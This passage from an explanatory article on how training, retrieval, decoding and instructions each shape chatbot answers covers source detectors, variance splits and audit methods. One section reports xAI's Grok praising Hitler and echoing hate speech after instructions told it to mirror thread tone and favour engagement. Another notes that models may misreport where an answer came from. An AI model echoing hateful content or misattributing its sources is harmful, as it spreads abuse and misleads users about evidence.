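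This is also the method's main weakness, because a model may know a fact and still take it from a retrieved passage. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could give the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them and relied on memory for only 29 (13.2%). Among the 205 claims where it could not give the number unaided, 6 (2.9%) came from memory. The detector is quite good at identifying what the model knew but much worse at identifying what it used, with an AUROC of only 0.65 within the 220 known claims.

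### When a warning would be worth it

A chatbot could use such a detector to flag claims that probably came from memory. Each correct flag prevents a misleading citation, and each false flag casts doubt on a sound one. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, and suppose that missing a memory claim is c times as bad as raising a false flag. The average gain per flag is

$$pc - (1-p) = p(1+c) - 1$$

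so flagging pays only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If both errors are equally bad, more than half the flags have to be correct. The best result for any of the six models was 45%. Out of 100 flags, 45 would be right and 55 would wrongly tell the reader that a claim from the passages came from memory. Few claims come from memory in the first place, so even a detector that ranks claims fairly well raises mostly false alarms.

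The conclusion depends on treating the two errors as equal. A false flag may only make someone check a good source, while a missed memory claim gives false evidence of where a fact came from. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, only a quarter of the flags need to be correct for flagging to be worthwhile. Flagging then cuts the total harm from errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by 7% or less for the other five. If a miss is five times as bad, the largest reduction is 46%, again for the largest Qwen, but it requires flagging 35% of all claims, and few readers would keep noticing a warning that appears so often.

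### Asking the model where it got the answer

A user can also simply ask the chatbot where an answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a simple factual question. After the model answered, they asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The usual results were:

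| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Source the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

A model might produce such a report by looking back at the document to check whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers used the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model reads or writes, for use in processing later tokens. A token's stored results depend on everything before it, so the word "Paris" in an answer leaves different numbers in the cache depending on which document the model read earlier.

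The researchers first let a model read the false document and answer "Tokyo". They then removed the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with the part for the sentence about Canada, and asked the model for the source of its answer. All four models still named the false document every time. The models could quote the replacement, so they had access to it. Conversely, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that said so never made it report the document as its source.

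Next, the researchers took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run the cache came from, even though the receiving run's words and document stayed the same. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, the reports followed the copied cache in at least 97% of cases.

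So the models' reports in these tests depended on something they had stored while answering, not on the document present when they were asked about the source. In the two smaller models, pushing the cached numbers in one particular direction also reversed nearly all the reports, while random pushes of the same size almost never did. Pushing in that direction while the model was still answering often changed the answer itself. When the context contained a false document and an instruction to use it, the push switched 71% of the smaller OLMo's answers and 51% of the smaller Qwen's to the memorized fact.

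That is a reason to think that source reports aren't always made up afterwards, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. This was sensible for studying the mechanism and removed few runs in most conditions, but it means that the near-perfect results don't measure how often models misreport. The researchers also used a single wording for the source question, and most of their documents had just one sentence.

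The first row of the table is harder to interpret than the others. When the answer is "Tokyo", it must have come from the document, and when the document is about Canada, "Paris" must have come from memory. But when the document contains "The capital of France is Paris", the answer is available from both sources, and the experiment doesn't establish which one the model used. The model's stored state may record that it used the document, or only that a relevant document was there. In the second case, a model could write a date from memory and mistakenly report a page that contains the date as its source. Most well-known facts in search answers are also available from both sources. The reports could be tested by collecting them first and then replacing the value in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, to see which source each model had relied on.

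In a chatbot product, the model's report of its source may also depend on how the software handles the conversation. Some software may drop the search results before the user's next message and have the model reprocess the remaining text. The stored state for the question and answer would then no longer reflect the page. Judging by the cache experiments, the model would probably attribute the answer to its own knowledge, even if it had copied the answer from the page.

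## Separating the contributions of the stages by experiment

Researchers can test how one stage of a chatbot affects its answers by changing that stage, holding everything else fixed and comparing the answers. For example, they can replace a year in the retrieved passages and ask the question again. The weights, instructions and decoding rule stay the same, so if the answers change by more than chance would explain, the passages must be the cause.

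Such comparisons can explain why a model answers the same question differently in two runs, or measure how much a stage raises the probability of a particular answer. These aims are easy to confuse. Training explains none of the difference between two runs, because the model uses the same weights in both, even when it could never have given either answer without certain pages in its corpus.

### Splitting the variation between runs

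Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot to recommend a vacuum cleaner, and the search returns one of two sets of pages. In this invented example, the search returns set A in 60% of runs, and a certain product then appears in 90% of answers. It returns set B in the other 40% of runs, and the product then appears in 20% of answers. Overall, the product appears in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of answers.

Let Y be 1 if the answer names the product and 0 if it does not, and let C be the set of pages. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

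$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid C]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)\big]$$

The first part measures how far the average answer moves when the pages change. The second measures how much the answers still vary when the pages stay the same. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which gives:

| Part | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Between page sets (retrieval) | 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.62)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.62)² | 0.118 |
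| Within page sets (decoding) | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.118 |
| Total | 0.62 × 0.38 | 0.236 |

Retrieval and decoding each account for half of the variation. But if retrieval returned set A in 95% of runs, its share would fall to 20%, and if it returned set A every time, its share would be zero. The pages would still affect the model as strongly as before. A share of variance therefore describes how a product behaves now, and is a poor guide to what would happen if someone took the pages off the web.

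An experimenter can estimate the split between retrieval and decoding without listing every set of pages that retrieval could return. For a yes-or-no outcome, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the variance, so two fresh runs disagree 47.1% of the time here. If the model instead answers twice from the pages retrieved in one run, the answers disagree 23.6% of the time. That is half the original rate, so decoding accounts for half the variance.

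The word "retrieval" hides some decoding, however, because a random draw in a search query can decide which pages come back.

Developers can use their own logs to find where two runs diverge. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put each of 739 questions ten times to a working system that answers questions about product documentation. A language model compared every pair of answers to the same question and judged that the two answers differed in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. For each differing pair, the researchers looked for the first step at which the two runs diverged.

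| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or wording of the searches | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps or rounds of searching | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

In 20.1% of the differing pairs, the first difference was the number of searches the model ran at once in the first round. Differences between runs affected whether the system found the right page. It did so in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%.

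The method attributes all the variation between two runs to their earliest difference, so these percentages are not shares of variance. Two runs that searched differently might also have written different answers from identical pages. The 18% is therefore closer to a minimum for the variation that arises in the final writing. It includes 185 pairs that contradicted each other on a fact after following the same steps. To measure retrieval's share properly, the researchers would have had to hold the search results fixed and generate the answers again.

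### Subtracting ordinary repeats

Any before-and-after comparison needs a baseline, since some answers would have changed anyway. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured this baseline along with the effect of expanding the searchable collection of web pages from one section to seven. They kept the model, prompt and search method fixed. For each of 400 questions, they generated two answers with the small collection and two with the large one.

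Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so adding the new pages accounted for only about 10 percentage points. Asking each question once before the expansion and once after would have made its effect look about twice as large as it was. Comparing exact wording would have exaggerated the effect even more, since wording differed 81.2% of the time between collections and 74.8% within them.

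For 40 of the questions, the model gave the same answer twice before the collection was expanded and a different answer twice afterwards. Asked about a ship, it answered "The Devastator" both times with the small collection and "The Executor", a different ship, both times with the large one. Accuracy over all 400 questions fell by only 1.5 points, because the new pages corrected some answers and made others wrong. An average score can therefore hide most of what a stage does. On 200 questions from a second test, the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

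### Crossing training with retrieval

Measuring the contribution of training takes at least two models, ideally trained on corpora that differ only in whether they include the pages stating a fact. The experimenter then asks each model about the fact with and without a retrieved page that states it. This is a crossed design, meaning that it covers every combination of the two factors. Suppose the models answer correctly this often (the numbers are invented):

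| | No page retrieved | Page retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the corpus | 5% | 90% |
| Fact in the corpus | 70% | 95% |

Training on the fact adds 65 points when no page is retrieved. Retrieving the page adds 85 points when the model has not learned the fact. If these effects were additive, the two together would add 150 points, but they add only 90. The difference, 95 − 70 − 90 + 5 = −60 points, is called the interaction.

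Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since no probability can exceed 100%. Log-odds have no upper limit, and adding the two effects on that scale predicts 99.75% for the last cell. The model reaches only 95%, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum on that scale too.

Because of the interaction, the credit for each stage depends on which one comes first in the calculation:

| Order | Credit to training | Credit to retrieval |
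|---|---|---|
| Training first | 65 points | 25 points |
| Retrieval first | 5 points | 85 points |
| Average of the two | 35 points | 55 points |

The last row gives the Shapley values, 0.35 and 0.55 as probabilities. They are a reasonable way to divide the full gain of 0.90, but they are less useful for decisions because they don't show the effect of changing one stage while the other stays in place. A company whose model has already learned the fact would lose 25 points by switching off search, and one with a reliable search tool would gain 5 points by adding the fact to the corpus.

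Few researchers can afford to train a model twice for such a test, though O'Brien and colleagues came close with their filtered and unfiltered biology models. The NanoKnow study used a cheaper but less controlled method, comparing facts inside and outside one model's corpus.

Testing combinations of changes within a retrieval system takes far fewer resources, and the effects often fail to add up there too. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) varied eight steps, with two to five options for each. It tested 167 of the 30,720 possible combinations and ran 138 smaller tests. The three changes that most improved the search results on their own were adding a reranker, switching off a rule that favours variety in the results, and labelling each chunk of text with information about its document. The separate gains added up to 46.6%, but a system that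 combined the changes improved by only 17.2%. Across 17 such combinations, the gain fell short of the sum of the separate gains by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

The researchers suggest that the changes partly overlap, because a reranker already filters out some of the results that the variety rule lets in. They also found that a stronger answering model helped a simple retrieval system far more than an elaborate one. But gains in how closely the answers followed the retrieved text were roughly additive. An experiment on one outcome therefore can't show whether two stages overlap on another.

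### Wording, knowledge and random draws

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the sources of a model's uncertainty by the same principle. They varied one thing at a time, collected five answers and grouped them by meaning. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers' total probability. This entropy is zero if all five answers mean the same thing.

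To measure uncertainty from the input, the researchers asked the model five paraphrases of a question and used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. To measure uncertainty from the model's knowledge, they fine-tuned five versions with different random seeds and asked each the original question. To measure uncertainty from decoding, they sampled five answers from one model. When they asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 who voiced Gomez in a cartoon of *The Addams Family*, it correctly answered John Astin under greedy decoding but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy under sampling, so its uncertainty on this question came from decoding.

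The table shows how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones on general-knowledge questions, as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |

The input and decoding measures help predict errors, especially together. The error rate was 17% when both were low and 83% when both were high. But Taparia and colleagues warn that the three measures are not separate parts of one total. An ambiguous question can spread the model's probabilities over several readings, which raises the decoding measure as well as the input one.

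The knowledge measure did no better than guessing, a serious weakness for anyone trying to find out what a model has learned. This is probably because all five versions start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same examples. If the corpus lacked a fact, all five lack it and may give the same wrong answer. The original Gemma model consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, while the answer key lists *The Kentuckian*. Agreement among the five versions can't reveal a gap they share, but comparing models trained with and without the relevant pages could.

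None of the measures scored above 0.6 on school mathematics. The researchers marked answers by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer, which is a crude way to mark mathematics, so those results deserve little weight.

### Sixty thousand answers from three chatbots

People outside the companies cannot hold a chatbot's search results fixed, but they can ask the same question many times. In *Ask Again* (November 2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer reported 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot 200 questions that call for a list, such as products or health advice, and repeated each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States.

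Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Even when two lists contained the same items, they put a different one first 8.1% of the time. The researchers also scored how similar two lists were, giving the top places the most weight and identical lists a score of 1. Because ChatGPT reveals some of its search queries and sources, they could check whether runs with similar searches also gave similar answers.

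| Pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.73 |
| Same query, different cited websites | 0.77 |
| Same query, same cited websites | 0.82 |

If the queries and websites determined the answer, the last figure would be close to 1. The rows cover somewhat different mixes of questions, so the increases are only a rough guide, but most of the disagreement clearly remains. For all three chatbots, the correlation between shared websites and similar answers was weak, at 0.06 to 0.11.

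Busch-Geertsema and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate retrieval from generation, routing or the company's own experiments. Perplexity's results suggest that decoding causes the remaining variation. It reported a single query across all 50 runs in about three-quarters of cases, and two runs with sources shared 85% of their websites on average, yet its lists were no more stable than Gemini's. But the same website can supply a different page or excerpt, and a company may send some requests to another version of its software.

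In Reddit Answers, by contrast, matching sets of posts almost always led to nearly identical answers, so a split measured on one product can't be assumed for another, and it may not even hold within one product. Goyal and colleagues found that results for small Reddit communities were considerably less reproducible than those for large ones, and warned that auditing only popular topics would make the system look more stable than it is. In *Ask Again*, the particular question accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in stability, while topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5%.

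### Fixed evidence, live search and memory

Chen and Koudas had more control because they could choose what the models read. They asked the small models behind their ChatGPT and Gemini data to rank brands, then measured how well the rankings from two identical prompts agreed. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of brand pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of the pairs kept their order.

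| What the model could use | ChatGPT's model | Gemini's model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed product profiles | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Live search | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Memory alone | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Both models were most consistent when the evidence was fixed. Compared with memory alone, live search made ChatGPT's model slightly more consistent and Gemini's less consistent. The effect of search seems to depend on how much information a model has in memory. For little-known vendors of business software, agreement rose from 0.36 with memory alone to 0.59 with search.

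The gap between fixed profiles and live search doesn't isolate retrieval's contribution. The profiles were tidy, equally long descriptions written for the experiment, so the evidence differed in quality as well as stability. Freezing the results of a real search would separate the effects of quality and stability. Agreement between runs also doesn't show accuracy, since a model can rank brands in the same wrong order every time.

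### Why benchmark scores look steadier

Repeating a run can seem to matter very little in tests with fixed answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of prompting one model and, separately, 12 models, running each 30 times on six sets of tasks. The repeat effect accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores on individual questions in the first comparison and 0.6% in the second. Task, question, system and their interactions accounted for most of the rest.

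But the repeat effect in that calculation is a shift that affects a whole run, as when run 7 does better than run 8 across a set of questions. If run 7 gets one question right and another wrong while run 8 does the reverse, their total scores are the same. Most of this question-by-question variation ends up in the unexplained part, which was about a quarter of the total variation.

In an invented benchmark of 400 questions, a model gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. Two runs disagree on 18% of the questions, but the disagreements mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the overall score is only √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The model therefore looks stable to a developer who compares scores, but a user who asks one question gets no benefit from the averaging. Benchmarks also mix very easy and very hard questions, which increases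 the total variance and makes the share due to repeats look smaller. The *Ask Again* questions, by contrast, often have many acceptable answers, and the researchers counted every change of list.

Even the averages vary somewhat between runs. In one *ReasonBENCH* test, the best prompting method outperformed the second-best in only 77% of paired runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not noticeably reduce this variation, so random token sampling alone cannot explain it.

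*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise in a test score into two parts, one from resampling answers to the same questions and one from the choice of questions. The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance. Rerunning the test reduces only the first part, so a developer who reruns one small test a thousand times will learn the model's score on it very precisely but still know little about how the model would do on other questions.

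Question wording is another source of variance. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar changes that left the correct answers the same. They applied the law of total variance, with question and wording in place of pages and draws, and found that wording accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each version only once, so it also includes any variation that repeating the same wording would have produced.

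### Finding the cause of Grok's replies

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its training, the posts it read, its instructions or deliberate provocation by users could each have caused this. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote at first that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI's later statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, the company ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see whether a behaviour disappears. The passage on these tests, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, names three lines. One told Grok that it was "not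 afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, the lines in Grok's instructions led it to put engagement above its values in some cases and to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. This account is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone because the timing and the ablations both point to the instructions. Two of the lines contain nothing offensive, but they told Grok to match the tone of the posts, and some posts were hateful, so the cause looks like an interaction between instructions and context. xAI's account gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether another model would have reacted the same way.

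A week later, the newer Grok 4 produced the same word through a different stage. When asked for its surname, it had no answer, searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" story. xAI corrected this by changing the model's instructions, which, as Willison records, now told it not to trust web sources about its own identity. The word had come from retrieval, although xAI made the fix in the instructions. The stage at which a developer fixes a problem is therefore weak evidence of where it began.

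### Auditing a closed product

An outsider can't delete lines from a hidden system prompt, but can still make several useful comparisons:

| Step | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | How much answers vary when the user changes nothing | Which stage causes the variation |
| Turn search off | Whether the answer needs search | Which source the model used when both were available |
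| Replay the queries | Which pages a query returns, and how often they change | Unreported queries and the exact excerpts the model read |
| Fix the passages | Variation after retrieval, and the effect of changing one passage | Whether the product treats its own search results the same way |
| Change the model | Whether the answer depends on the model | Which part of training, or which default setting, makes the difference |

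Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Suppose the vacuum cleaner appears in 62% of answers with search on and 45% with search off. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 17-point difference. The difference reaches twice its standard error at about 67 runs of each. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the item a chatbot most often put first when that item led the runner-up by at least 40 points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

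The runs for both conditions should also be close together in time, because products change. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, compared only runs made within 24 hours of each other, to keep changes over time out of their estimate of random variation. When Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website, two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations. An auditor who tests with search on in June and off in September could confuse such changes with the effect of search. Alternating the two conditions on the same day avoids this problem.

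Turning search off is the easiest test to misread. A model that still gives the same answer can produce it from memory, but it may have copied the answer from a page when search was on. Turning search off can also change the model's instructions, since Anthropic's apps use different system prompts with search on and off.

Checking for missing citations can't replace an experiment that turns search on and off. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user hadn't named, no cited page supported the mention in 46% of cases, which suggests that memory plays a large part. But *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cautions that an answer with no citations may still rest on a search that the product didn't show or on text it didn't credit. Tannenbaum's company, Aiso, sells services in this market. In its own tests, four of 16 questions produced no citations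 in any of ten runs, and the warning means that even those answers may not have come from memory alone.

Auditors who use a replay need to check that the copy behaves like the original. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions, 59% of the pages ChatGPT cited had also appeared among its citations in the last two weeks of the original collection. Overlap within the original collection was only slightly higher, at 65%, so the replay was a good stand-in for the API they had studied. It would be a much worse stand-in for ChatGPT's website, which cites mostly different pages.

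Fixing the passages is the strongest of these tests. The auditor turns search off, pastes the text of the retrieved pages into a prompt, and has the model answer many times, then repeats the runs with one passage removed or altered. This also resolves correlations that could run either way. Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same question in which the searches never named the company. GPT mentioned the company 40 points more often in runs that cited its website, and Gemini 49 points more often. The page may have led the model to name the company, or the model may have cited the page because it was already going to name the company. If the auditor adds or removes only the company's page and keeps the other pages the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from that page. Changing the order of the passages between runs keeps position from distorting the result.

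The auditor should also keep the passages fixed when changing the model, because a different model writes different queries and so reads different pages. With live search, *Ask Again* found that ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer to a question about folk sports in the Indian state of Karnataka, while Perplexity never listed it. That difference is too consistent to be chance, but the test can't show whether it comes from the models or their searches.

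Smaller differences between models may be only noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions about values and varied the random seed and the wording. In 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, the variation within the model was larger than the spread between models. They added the variation from seed and wording together, which is a strict test, and treating the two as independent would lower the count. Even so, one answer from each of two models is not enough to compare them.

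Even when a difference between two companies' models is confirmed, it could come from the corpus, post-training, model size or default settings, since all of these differ. Open models allow a narrower comparison. A pretrained model and the assistant made from it share a corpus, so giving both the same passages, prompt format and decoding rule isolates the effect of post-training.
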